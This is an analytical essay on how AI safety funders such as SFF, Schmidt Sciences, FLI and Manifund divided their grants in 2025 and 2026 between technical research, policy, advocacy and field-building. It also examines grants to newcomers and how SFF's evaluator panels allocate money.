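Some of these choices are debatable. MIRI's reputation would suggest technical research, since it was for years the best-known centre of alignment theory, but by 2025 it had turned mainly to public argument and to studying how governments could enforce a halt. SecureBio is hard to place because its work spans two causes. Its grants were evidently counted only as biosecurity, since the low figure for that cause exactly equals the total of the SecureDNA and SecureBio grants. But *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, the frontier labs' industry body, also lists a SecureBio project in technical AI safety, which evaluates whether AI agents can carry out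 tasks that could enable large-scale harm.

With these categories, the twenty grants divide as follows.

| Kind of work | Low | High | Mixed grants split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | $1.3M (6%) | $5.1M (26%) | 15% |
| Policy research | $1.7M (9%) | $7.8M (39%) | 23% |
| Advocacy | $2.4M (12%) | $8.6M (43%) | 27% |
| Field-building | $1.3M (7%) | $4.8M (24%) | 14% |
| Other | $2.9M (15%) | $5.1M (25%) | 20% |
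| *Policy research and advocacy together* | *$8.6M (43%)* | *$12.0M (60%)* | *50%* |

The separate ranges for policy research and advocacy are almost too wide to be useful, because the AI Futures Project, MIRI and the Foundation for American Innovation, which together received $4.4 million, could belong to either category. Combining the two removes most of the uncertainty. Their combined share is well ahead of technical research, and still leads by 43 per cent to 26 per cent if every doubtful grant is counted as technical research. Putting technical research ahead would take a bolder reclassification, such as also counting the AI Futures Project's forecasts as technical research.

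The smaller grants don't seem to change this. Ten grants that went fairly clearly to policy research or advocacy, including those to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Encode AI, total about $4.2 million. Ten that went fairly clearly to technical work, including those to METR, the interpretability group Timaeus and several independent theorists, total about $2.3 million. This comparison is rough because it leaves out dozens of grants that are harder to sort.

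These figures are recommendations, and the sums actually paid could be quite different. About $9.7 million of the round was in matching pledges, which pay out only if a group raises money elsewhere, and $6.5 million of that was for the twenty largest recipients. MIRI could collect $1,392,000 of its $1,607,000 only by raising the same amount from other donors by the end of 2025. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose a rate of 25 cents per outside dollar, so it needed nearly $2.8 million from others to collect its full pledge of $696,000. Choosing a pledge also raised an applicant's evaluation, because SFF's software counted the outside money in its favor. A recommendation may therefore be large partly because the applicant chose a matching pledge.

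A few groups received more than the list's recommended amounts. The evaluators settled on $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety, but it had already received a Speculation Grant of $433,911 and kept the larger amount. These excesses totaled only $0.59 million across the round.

### A more technical list in 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 was nearly twice as large, and its biggest grants went to a rather different set of organisations. The totals here combine Tallinn's money, his matching pledges and Moskovitz's money for each recipient on the fund's list. Lightcone Infrastructure has the largest total ($3.68 million), followed by Oath Technologies ($2.98 million), Atlas Computing ($2.78 million), METR ($2.20 million) and the Effective Institutions Project ($2.19 million). The other seven in the top twelve are the AI Alignment Foundation, Palisade Research, the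 Oxford China Policy Lab, ACS Research, PauseAI Global, the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation and the AI Futures Project.

| | Twelve largest in 2025 | Twelve largest in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $14.5M | $24.9M |
| Share of the round | 42% | 39% |
| Technical research | 0–21% | 26–53% |
| Policy research and advocacy | 54–68% | 27–34% |
| Field-building | 9–28% | 15–22% |
| Other | 10–16% | 5–17% |

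The low figure for technical research in 2026 includes only Atlas Computing, METR and ACS Research. The high figure adds Palisade and two recipients that are hard to classify. SFF lists its grant to Oath Technologies only as general support through Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up scientific teams, so the work could be technical research or something else. The AI Alignment Foundation might do research or support other researchers. Even without these two, the technical share for 2026 is higher than the highest plausible share for 2025.

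The disappearance of some large 2025 recipients explains more of the change than Moskovitz's arrival as a second donor. The AI Policy Institute, MIRI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode AI received recommendations worth $4.5 million in 2025, and none of them has a grant of its own on the 2026 list. Moskovitz's arrival doesn't fit the numbers because Tallinn contributed $5.2 million to the three clearly technical grants, counting his pledges, and Moskovitz contributed only $1.3 million.

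The list doesn't show why some organizations are missing. They may not have applied, or evaluators may have preferred other applicants. Manifund also reports that SFF's operating company did not process some grants its evaluators had recommended, so an organization may be missing even if evaluators recommended funding it.

### Film-makers, professors and unnamed grantees

Schmidt Sciences' AI safety grants are nearly all for research. Its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects to develop technical methods for testing and evaluating large language models. The grantees include Yoshua Bengio at Mila, a research institute in Quebec, Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon University and Arvind Narayanan at Princeton University. Bengio has warned of human extinction, while Narayanan is well known for criticising exaggerated claims about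 AI, so the programme evidently doesn't require its grantees to share one view of the danger. Manifund lists a second group of 21 Schmidt Sciences projects, awarded around early 2026 with no published total, on the computing that models do while answering.

Nearly all of this money is for technical research because Schmidt chose the subject of the call before it saw any applications. Its choice of subject is better evidence of its priorities than its selection of the 27 winners.

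The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does nearly the opposite. Its largest grant in 2025, $2.3 million, went to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, which does research and promotes its findings. Another $1.95 million went to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which tries to shape policy, promote research and build a community. HITRECORD, a film and television producer, got $1 million to make online content about AI's risks.

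The other five grants total about $1.8 million. Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* describes a journalism project on the relationship between technology companies and governments, a faith-based initiative in Utah, a programme to imagine hopeful futures, the Institute for Family Studies' project on "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", and a fellowship that starts people on policy careers in Europe.

At most a third of this $7.08 million went to technical research, and that counts the whole of the largest grant. FLI appears to be trying to reach people whom researchers and think tanks usually don't, such as religious communities, parents and people who watch videos online. However, the page presents these eight grants only as highlights among FLI's institutional grants. FLI made many other grants in 2025 through requests for proposals that it lists elsewhere, and it also ran a PhD fellowship,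 now paused. Its complete record is almost certainly more academic than these eight grants.

Outsiders know Macroscopic's portfolio mostly through a few past grantees. *Macroscopic Ventures*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site about effective altruism, lists four: the Institute for Law and AI, which does policy research; the Cooperative AI Foundation; the Center on Long-Term Risk; and a New York University programme on minds and ethics. The last studies which beings have minds that matter morally. That work is central to what Macroscopic cares about, but it goes under "other" here because it isn't research on making AI safe for people or on rules for AI.

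The Cooperative AI Foundation, which Macroscopic set up with $15 million according to EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*, makes grants of its own. Some of that money has since gone to universities, including $500,000 to a Carnegie Mellon laboratory, led by Vincent Conitzer, that studies how AI systems should make decisions when they interact. A record that stops at the first recipient would count this $500,000 as institution-building, even though it went on to fund technical research. SFF's grants to individual researchers don't have this problem.

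Astralis Foundation gave more than $30 million to over 15 grantees in its first 18 months. Only three are publicly named, and all three work on policy or field-building. Its joint call with Macroscopic for projects on middle powers is better evidence of what it wants. Four of the call's five themes are about what governments should do, and the fifth is about growing the field.

Longview Philanthropy has disclosed even less. Its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, but Longview gives no amounts. Longview told donors in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for its public fund, that its grantmakers could "fill strategic gaps". If they do, a full list of grants would partly reflect what other funders had neglected, and Longview might appear to favour hardware research only because nobody else was funding it.

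Some grants also fund one kind of work to support another. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, made five grants in the first half of 2026. Some were meant to help regulators who have the authority to test frontier models but lack the means to do it well. Designing these tests is technical research, but the aim is to make existing rules work. Whether such a grant counts as research or policy therefore depends on whether it is classified by its activity or its intended impact.

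### What the records leave out

Every grant on SFF's 2025 list is general support, either for an organisation or for a project within it. Palisade's entry would look the same whether evaluators backed it for its experiments, its briefings for politicians or its staff. Outsiders can learn almost nothing from some entries. For example, the $564,000 recommended for Medronho is listed as "General support of Medronho".

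Restricting a grant to one kind of work doesn't fully settle what it supports, because the grant can free up the organisation's other money. If a funder pays for FAR.AI's experiments, for example, the group can spend its unrestricted donations on governance work instead. Legal limits on the recipient are sometimes a better guide. A grant to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which exists to do advocacy, is more clearly meant for advocacy than a grant to the research charity it grew out of.

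Fiscal sponsorship also causes errors. A sponsor is a charity that receives money on behalf of a project that isn't a charity itself. Lightcone Infrastructure did this in 2025 for the theorists John Wentworth and David Lorell and for two projects, AI Lab Watch and Missing Measures. Someone who read only the column for receiving charities would credit Lightcone with $2.51 million instead of $1.31 million, and would count Wentworth and Lorell's research as field-building.

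American charities' tax filings, which are among the sources for Manifund's grants database, Trace, can contain the same error. *Announcing Trace* says the team built it because they kept needing to know how much money a group had raised and what a funder was paying for. By 1 November 2026, it covered $3.5 billion in more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders. Trace is the best place to look up a single organisation.

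Trace is less useful for sorting portfolios because its categories are cause areas, which can separate AI safety from animal welfare but not a lobbying group from a laboratory. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the categories and that they may be wrong, and says the totals for funders that don't report are guesses. Lightcone Commons was still marked "planned" on a list of Trace's sources with update dates from late August.

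Grant records can omit most of a funder's giving. Trace estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) has given $47 million, but itemises only 9 per cent of that, or a little over $4 million. Trace has 49 records for the fund, which says it has made more than 150 grants. AISTOF gave about $4.5 million through its public Manifund account in 2025 and 2026, so most of the itemised grants probably went through that account. They are a poor sample of the fund's giving because people who post a proposal on a public website are likely to differ from those who approach JueYan Zhang privately, and a group doing delicate political work has more reason to avoid publicity.

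Co-funding makes funders look alike. FAR.AI's supporters in 2025 included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum runs. A comparison based only on grantees' names would count FAR.AI equally for all four, though SFF's $919,000 was only about 3 per cent of the $30 million that FAR.AI raised. Schmidt and Tallinn have also put money into the AI Safety Fund, so some of Tallinn's money may have reached FAR.AI through both SFF and the AI Safety Fund.

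Grants from a pooled fund don't show what each contributor would have chosen to support. AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences joined the UK AI Security Institute's pooled alignment fund, and the institute chose 60 grantees from more than 800 applications. OpenAI's contribution of £5.6 million is public, but AISTOF's and Schmidt's contributions are not. AISTOF evidently thought alignment research was worth funding, but the 60 awards don't show which applicants it would have picked.

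Finally, grant records omit rejected applicants, so the share of grants going to each kind of work may not reflect a fund's preferences. Suppose 80 technical researchers and 20 advocates apply to a fund, which supports eight researchers and four advocates. Two-thirds of its grants are for research, but it accepted 10 per cent of the researchers and 20 per cent of the advocates, which suggests that it prefers advocacy. Nobody outside SFF can do this calculation for its rounds, because it doesn't publish the names of everyone who applied.

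The pool of candidates also differs between funders. SFF's evaluators mostly see people whom its Speculators have already approved. Evaluators for Lightcone Commons can recommend any organisation, including ones that never applied. Macroscopic and Astralis mostly look for grantees themselves, which gives them more freedom to choose but limits them to people they can find.

### Differences too large to explain away

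Even with these caveats, Schmidt Sciences and SFF funded different kinds of work in 2025. Schmidt's 27 projects are technical even under the strictest classification. Policy research and advocacy received more of SFF's largest grants than technical research did, even under a classification that favours technical research. Co-funding can't have created that gap, since shared grantees make two portfolios look more alike. Differences in who applied might have widened it, but Schmidt chose to ask only for scientific projects and SFF chose not to. Schmidt also funds mostly academics, while SFF funds mostly independent nonprofits.

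FLI's interest in film, religion and family life also seems real. It has spent at least a million dollars on these areas, which Schmidt's safety programme has never funded, and that difference would remain even if all of FLI's other grants turned out to be technical. SFF has recently moved slightly in the same direction, giving $295,000 to the Institute for Family Studies in 2026.

SFF's move towards technical research between 2025 and 2026 is too large to be explained by uncertainty about how to label its grants. It is less clear that SFF's views changed, because the twelve largest grants make up well under half of each round, SFF uses different evaluators from year to year, and a few strong technical applications could account for most of the change. Macroscopic and Astralis probably lean towards policy research and cooperation between countries, judging from their past grantees and joint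 call, but a few large unpublished grants to technical laboratories could prove this wrong.

SFF's 2025 list doesn't show whether the funder prefers think tanks or campaigners, because too many of its largest grantees are both. There is no way to judge Longview's preference until it publishes grant amounts, or AISTOF's until Zhang publishes the hundred or so grants missing from Trace.

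## Grants to newcomers and grants to established groups

Funders who want the same kind of work can still disagree about whom to fund. A grant for alignment research might go to a laboratory with 30 staff or to someone who has just finished an online course. This choice only partly overlaps with the choice between field-building and direct work. For example, MATS is an established organisation that does field-building by training newcomers. Timaeus was a new team with an untested idea when it got its first research grant, and it did direct work from the start.

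### The case for field-building

The basic argument for capacity-building is that persuading one equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety nearly doubles your own lifetime impact and takes little time. Asya Bergal (2026), who makes field-building grants at Coefficient Giving, calls this the naive version in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, because it depends on how good your own work would have been and how easy people are to persuade. Bergal thinks they are quite easy to persuade.

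The main evidence is a survey from 2023. Coefficient asked a few hundred people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on catastrophic risks to list the four biggest influences on their careers, without suggesting answers. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. A quarter named a university group, and a fifth named 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. But the survey mostly reached people who had stayed in or near the field, so it can't show how many others went through the same programmes and left. Some of those who stayed would have entered the field anyway.

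80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* (2026) makes a rough allowance for that last problem. BlueDot Impact's courses have reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time on AI safety. If the courses made each of those people about 10 per cent more likely to join, BlueDot, which then had a team of seven, would be responsible for nearly 100 careers. The 10 per cent is a guess. At 2 per cent, the figure would be about 20, which is still respectable for seven people.

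The case for small grants also rests on a shortage of suitable people. BlueDot Impact's *The Bridge*, which describes a planned grant programme, says the field's biggest bottleneck is "getting the right people to go all-in", ahead of ideas or funding. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient's Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2025), reported that funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to see. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that the supply of founders depends partly on how hard it is to try. Most people have to weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job, and a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens.

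Small early grants may also be a cheap way to find out who is good. Manifund tells its regrantors to look within their own networks for people whom larger funders haven't noticed, and to "fund people, not projects". The German GTR fund also prefers to fund people over projects. Manifund is less keen on groups that have already raised more than $1 million, because they should be able to find the big funders without its help.

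### A pipeline built for researchers

Even people who accept all this may think the field is training the wrong newcomers. Christopher Clay (2025), in *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, counted more than 20 full-time fellowships for people entering AI safety, and knew of only three for people who didn't want to be researchers. Yet when 25 leaders in effective altruism were asked which skills they most needed, leadership, policy expertise and media engagement ranked highest.

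Clay thinks research fellowships work as a filter. They accept fewer than 5 per cent of applicants, and the people who get in are much more likely to stay in the field. Some of them later run organisations or do advocacy, which is probably their second-best skill. Someone who narrowly missed a fellowship, but might have been an outstanding advocate, concludes that the field has no place for them.

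Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, published similar figures in April 2026. They expected research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people during the year, compared with about 300 people trained for all other roles. They wrote that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract zero to five, even when hundreds of people apply. Both organisations run training programmes, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but they say it matches what about 30 senior leaders told them.

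The best reply to Clay came from an experienced hiring manager in the comments, who said they had taught researchers to manage people adequately but couldn't teach professional managers enough technical understanding to set good priorities. A mathematician who used to be a civil servant agreed, and described teaching maths to non-technical people at one organisation until all of them dropped out. This is a good argument about hiring the head of a research team, but a weaker one about communications or operations, which are among the roles that Kairos and Constellation find hard to fill.

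Their own response was the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for generalists, though its first 27 residents won't do much to balance 2,000 research fellows. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026), the residents' projects include workshops for professionals entering the field and a talent directory for several organisations to share.

### The case for people who are ready now

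People disagree about how much short timelines weaken the case for training newcomers. One commenter on Bergal's post, who expects AI to outperform top human experts in 2028, guessed that half the people who start in the next year will never catch up with the models' research ability. Another commenter replied that newcomers often do useful work within a year, including some who are still at university. Kairos and Constellation think training is worthwhile even if less than three years remain. They add that AI may automate safety research sooner than most other jobs in the field, which, if true, is a reason to train organisers before researchers.

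In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly on the technical side. They described a shortage of senior people who can supervise juniors, so even organisations with money hire only people who need little supervision. They said AI tools were making this worse, because juniors tended to accept bad AI-written code that experienced engineers would catch, and someone then had to rewrite it. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. These are impressions from a small sample, but MATS's work is training juniors, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

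The shortage of supervisors also weakens the case for funding established groups, which supporters of direct work say can absorb more money. A laboratory whose senior staff are fully occupied can't usefully double in size. It can buy more computing power or pay people better, but beyond that it needs more experienced researchers, who take several years to train.

Larger grants take less of the grantmakers' time per dollar. Coefficient expects a new grantmaker to direct $30 million. That would take about 55 decisions at the average size of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants, and about 9,500 at the average size of BlueDot's smallest grants.

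Some people also worry that field-building makes AI more dangerous. Several commenters on Bergal's post pointed out that some of the people it trains go on to build more powerful AI, and one argued that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic was loosely a result of earlier field-building. Oliver Habryka replied that anyone who counts harms that broadly must count benefits just as broadly, including the existence of a community that had worried about the problem for years. Someone at MATS reported that about eight of its alumni work in safety for every one who works in capabilities. Whether that ratio is good enough depends on how much one capabilities researcher speeds up AI development, which nobody in the discussion had measured.

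Habryka thinks some field-building is predictably very good and some is predictably very bad. His rough test is whether a programme moves people into jobs that reward them for building more powerful AI or for helping others understand what is going on. A fellowship that mostly sends people to frontier labs would do badly on that test, even if they all joined safety teams.

Bergal's post includes testimony from Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a group that does technical safety work directly. He described Redwood and MATS as two philosophies for getting more safety research done, and said it was very unclear which had worked better. He thought that anyone who advised against working on MATS in its early days now looks wrong. Redwood has also taken on people who came through MATS and student workshops, so its direct work has depended on other people's field-building.

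### What average grants pay for

By late November 2026, BlueDot Impact's *Grants* page listed $11.9 million in awards across four programmes, more than Manifund had projected for the whole year. The table uses BlueDot's own figures, which include some biosecurity grants, and Manifund's figures for the other funders.

| Programme | Total | Grants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot rapid grants | $4.3M | 1,359 | $3,200 |
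| grantmaking.ai, 2026 round | $1.0M | 33 | $30,000 |
| Manifund, 2026 to 1 November | $7.05M | about 167 | $42,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), 2025 | $1.2M | 20 | $60,000 |
| BlueDot career transition grants | $5.3M | 84 | $63,000 |
| BlueDot media grants | $0.8M | 11 | $73,000 |
| BlueDot seed grants | $1.5M | 19 | $79,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), 2025 | $34.3M | 88 | $390,000 |
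| SFF, 2026 main round | $63.1M | 115 | $549,000 |
| *Coefficient Giving, 2025 (yardstick)* | *$409M* | *232* | *$1.8M* |

The funders' average grants are either below $80,000 or at least $390,000. The smaller grants typically pay for one person or a small project for some months, while the larger ones typically pay for part of an organisation's budget. Funders making the smaller grants have to trust a person, often on little evidence, whereas those making the larger ones can look at staff, accounts and past work.

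Averages don't show which kind of grant is better value. A $549,000 grant that covers a ten-person group for a year costs about $55,000 per person, a little less than BlueDot's average for a single career change. Some of the differences also come from funders' limits on grant size. BlueDot caps rapid grants at $20,000, and grantmaking.ai, a new initiative housed under Manifund, offered only $5,000 to $50,000.

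BlueDot's first rapid grants were even smaller. According to BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, the first 77 averaged about $650 and mostly paid for computing power and access to AI models. Grants since then have averaged about $3,300. According to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* page, people can now also get money for living costs, events and travel through a 15-minute application, and those who have taken or taught BlueDot's courses, or who are active in the community, are more likely to succeed. BlueDot has therefore already had a chance to observe many of these newcomers, which makes it less risky to decide in five days.

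BlueDot Impact asks much more of people who receive its career transition grants. According to its *Career Transition Grants* page, recipients must work full-time on the transition, send weekly updates, and return any unspent money if they find a job. Applicants need to show that they have already started, for example through research or organising, and BlueDot generally won't pay for a master's degree or a PhD. BlueDot also asks what the money would change, which might be only how soon they start or how ambitious they can be. They don't have to prove that they couldn't manage without the grant. This is a sensible way to think about counterfactual impact, but it relies on the applicant's own guess.

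Much of this money comes from Coefficient, the field's largest funder. In 2025 it gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and in September 2026 it transferred its own programme for career changers to BlueDot, with a grant to support it. Coefficient therefore supports newcomers through another organisation, even though its own average grant is high.

Only the grantmaking.ai round has a published success rate for applicants. It received 581 applications and funded 33, or just under 6 per cent. Reviewers screened out 143 and endorsed 91, so 58 endorsed applications got nothing from the round. At least for grants of that size, more projects seemed worth funding to a reviewer than the round had money for. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that good applicants are scarce, unless the scarcity is mainly among people who could use much larger sums.

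### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

For years, someone with an early idea and no connections could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund at any time. From 2017 onward, it made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million. Coefficient's single grant to Resolution is more than four times that total. The fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025, and its managers closed it in August 2026.

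In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), Caleb Parikh, the fund's outgoing lead, gave several reasons for closing it. The managers had other work that seemed more valuable to them, and many other funders now give small grants. Another reason involved the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that housed the fund. Most grants caused CEA no difficulty, but many of those Parikh was most excited about went to individuals or for-profit companies, or to work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy. These grants were legally complicated or put CEA's reputation at risk, and they took up a disproportionate amount of time. Parikh noticed that he had begun to limit the grants he considered to those CEA could easily handle.

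He called this a reasonable trade-off for CEA, but not the one he wanted to make. It still disadvantages mainly newcomers. An established nonprofit has a bank account, a board and usually charitable status. An individual working alone has none of these, and each grant to such a person needs its own legal work.

Of the fund's remaining $3.7 million, about $2.8 million was for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, where Parikh was one of the evaluators. Lightcone Commons has a separate channel for non-charitable grants, which suits the kinds of grants that had caused trouble. The other $0.9 million was a seed grant to the Transformative AI Fund, which CEA's EA Funds started to replace the old fund.

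Anyone can still apply to the new fund at any time. Most grants will be below $150,000, and almost none will be above $300,000. The new fund has a narrower scope than the old one, supporting biosecurity and nuclear work only where they involve AI. Individuals, companies and policy-adjacent projects remain eligible, and Parikh understood that CEA was working on ways to handle them more easily. He chose not to keep the old name because he thought the fund's reputation belonged to the people who had chosen its grants.

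The bigger change is in who chooses the grants. At the old fund, people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations judged the applications. Parikh doubts that full-time grantmaking helps anyone develop deep views about the field, and he doesn't think a shortage of evaluators' hours is the main obstacle to spending billions well. Coefficient, in its hiring appeal, treats that shortage as the main obstacle. The Transformative AI Fund has adopted Coefficient's approach, with a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, though Parikh advises him. By 1 November the fund had published no grants, and it warned on its application form of slower responses than usual.

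### What became of some early grants

One of the old fund's grants shows what its supporters hoped for. In 2022 it paid Marius Hobbhahn to do some safety research alongside his PhD. He then went through MATS, concluded that nobody was properly testing for deceptive AI, and founded Apollo Research. Apollo now has about 40 staff and has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

Manifund collected examples of successful small grants in 2026, while raising money for its regranting programme. In July 2023, its regrantors gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, who had been working independently for six months. He used the money to release SAE Lens, a software library for studying the internal workings of AI models, and now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. Neuronpedia received its first funding, $2,500, in the same month. It began as an idea for a game and became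 a set of interpretability tools used by Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A funder who had judged only the original idea might not have supported it. Another grant of $7,200 paid for five weeks of research on AI consciousness by Rob Long, who later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million.

Timaeus is the best example in Manifund's favor. In 2023 four regrantors gave $143,200 to Jesse Hoogland and his collaborators to find out whether developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training, was worth pursuing. One of the four, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland at MATS, so he knew things about him that an application wouldn't show. The team became Timaeus, which later merged into Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient's $160 million.

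Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* calculates the return on this grant as if Timaeus had been a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20 per cent of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023, which gives a 53-fold return. Manifund's share would then be worth about $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on regranting in total.

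The 20 per cent is meant to be cautious, since about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. If the right share is below about 14 per cent, the grant no longer covers the whole programme. A more serious problem is that the calculation measures only money raised. Coefficient's $160 million is for research that Resolution hasn't done yet, so the figure shows that Manifund's regrantors picked a team that a larger funder later chose to fund, but it doesn't show whether AI is any safer as a result.

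The start-up calculation also ignores what would have happened without the grant. Jesse Richardson (2025), in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, an earlier review for Manifund, thought the Timaeus team would probably have got its later funding anyway. He credited the regrantors with getting Timaeus started several months sooner and with more financial security. Hoogland agreed that the grant had saved months, and was "pretty sure" that early public support had also helped persuade the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. A head start of several months for a good research group is worth having for $143,200, but it is worth much less than a 24 per cent stake in everything the group did afterwards, which is roughly what the calculation gives Manifund.

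### What would show a success rate

Manifund argues that because its giving depends on rare hits, "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". One grant could indeed justify the programme if it did more good than the whole budget could have done elsewhere and no other grant did serious harm. But the same half-dozen successes could have come from 50 grants or from 500, and a donor deciding whether to fund the next one needs to know which. Manifund chose these examples after seeing how they turned out, with the help of an AI system that ranked its past grants.

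Richardson's review was a little more balanced. It included a grant for a 2024 survey of AI safety research that got about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous edition. A promised version for policymakers never appeared. One of the regrantors who had paid for the survey came to think less of it than Richardson did, though he would still have made the grant.

A real success rate has to cover every grant from a given period and use a definition of success set in advance. For career grants, success could mean working full-time on AI safety two years later. Someone other than the funder should check the results and count people who don't reply as unknown instead of leaving them out. Manifund already publishes all its regrants, so a complete list exists. BlueDot collects some outcomes by requiring a completion report for each rapid grant, and it may follow up on its career grants later.

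Even that wouldn't show what difference the money made, because many of the people who succeed would have done so without it. To measure that, the funder also has to follow similar people it turned down. The 58 applicants whom grantmaking.ai's reviewers endorsed but didn't fund would make a good comparison group for the 33 winners. The match would be imperfect because the winners were presumably somewhat stronger and some of the others will have found money elsewhere, but no other funder of newcomers has published anything as close to an experiment.

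BlueDot has made enough grants to do this by sampling. Following up a random sample of 100 of its 1,359 rapid grants would estimate the share that succeeded to within about ten percentage points. But the sample would probably miss the rare successes that the Transformative AI Fund and Manifund expect to justify their other grants. If three of the 1,359 turn out as well as Timaeus, the sample would miss all three about four times in five.

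## Panels that judged the same applicants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has several panels of evaluators judge the same applications in the same round. This makes it easier to tell whether a funder prefers one kind of work or happened to get better applications for it, which a list of grants can't show. When one panel gives an organisation over a million dollars and another gives it almost nothing, the difference must come from the evaluators or from the rules that turn their judgements into grants.

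The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls these panels tracks. The Main Track considers everything the fund cares about. According to SFF's *S-Process Tracks* (2026), the fund added the Freedom and Fairness Tracks in 2024, each with its own evaluators who focus on that value. In 2025 the Main Track had six evaluators and the other two had three each.

This is the closest thing in the field to a controlled comparison, but the evaluators don't judge independently, because they discuss the applications and revise their views during the round. SFF also publishes only the dollar amounts that each panel recommended, which are an imperfect guide to the opinions behind them.

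### How the S-process divides money

In the S-process, evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar to an applicant would do. The first dollar is usually worth the most, because an organisation meets its most pressing needs first. The donor decides how much money to entrust to each evaluator. Software then goes through the evaluators in turn, giving the next few dollars of each one's money to the applicant where that evaluator thinks they would do the most good.

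Suppose two evaluators judge two applicants, A and B. The first evaluator thinks A's first dollar is worth 6, and the second thinks it is worth nothing. Both think B's first dollar is worth 4. The value of each additional dollar falls linearly from these starting points, reaching zero by $1 million.

Suppose each evaluator has $300,000. The first spends it all on A, because even the last dollar is worth 4.2 to them, more than B's first dollar. The second spends it all on B, so A and B get $300,000 each. If the evaluators instead pool the $600,000 and average their values, A's first dollar is worth 3 and B's is worth 4. A then gets $200,000 and B gets $400,000, at which point another dollar to either applicant is worth 2.4. Compared with averaging, separate budgets are better for an applicant with one strong supporter and worse for one whom everyone likes fairly well.

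The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses both methods. It adds a simulated evaluator that averages the real evaluators' values. In 2025 this average evaluator directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the round. SFF says the process is meant to favour applicants that at least one evaluator is excited about, so the results don't represent the group's average opinion. For example, the fertility company Ovelle Bio received a $667,000 recommendation, although at least two evaluators wanted to disown it publicly.

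The size of a grant also depends on how much the applicant can use. Suppose an evaluator with $300,000 places equal value on the first dollar given to each of two applicants, but one could use up to $1 million and the other only $500,000. The evaluator would give $200,000 to the first applicant and $100,000 to the second. A small recommendation may therefore mean only that the applicant asked for little.

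### What each panel chose in 2025

The panels disagreed sharply about some of the round's largest recipients.

| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Encode AI | $12,000 | $504,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,245,000 | $26,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
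| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |
| FAR.AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |
| Palisade Research | $477,000 | $441,000 | $0 | $216,000 |

The Freedom panel may have liked confrontation, since MIRI argues for an international halt to AI development and Encode campaigns for legislation. By the same reasoning, the Main panel may have liked infrastructure and biosecurity, and the Fairness panel may have liked scholarly work on governance.

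The rest of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list supports only some of this. The Main panel gave $1.4 million to the AI Policy Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, compared with $812,000 from the Freedom panel, so it had no general objection to political pressure. Both panels also funded field-building, though mostly through different groups. The Main panel gave $289,000 to MATS Research, which got nothing from the Freedom panel. The Freedom panel gave $200,000 to AI Safety Camp, which also trains newcomers, and about $1 million to PIBBSS, which combines fellowships with research. The Main panel gave those two $12,000 between them.

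The Main and Freedom panels differed more clearly on biosecurity. The Main panel gave SecureDNA and SecureBio $2.18 million, while the Freedom panel gave them $77,000. The Fairness panel also seems to have had a real preference for academics. It gave $465,000 to a laboratory at Cornell University, an AI governance group at Oxford and a collaboration with a cybersecurity centre at Berkeley, none of which got anything from the Main panel.

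The Freedom Track's name is a poor guide to what its evaluators supported. Applicants could flag their work as relevant to freedom, fairness or both. Applications flagged for freedom, with or without fairness, received $11.82 million from all the panels together. The Freedom panel alone directed $13.99 million, so at least $2.17 million of its money went to applications that weren't flagged for freedom. SFF says its evaluators crossed track boundaries so much that the distinctions became less meaningful.

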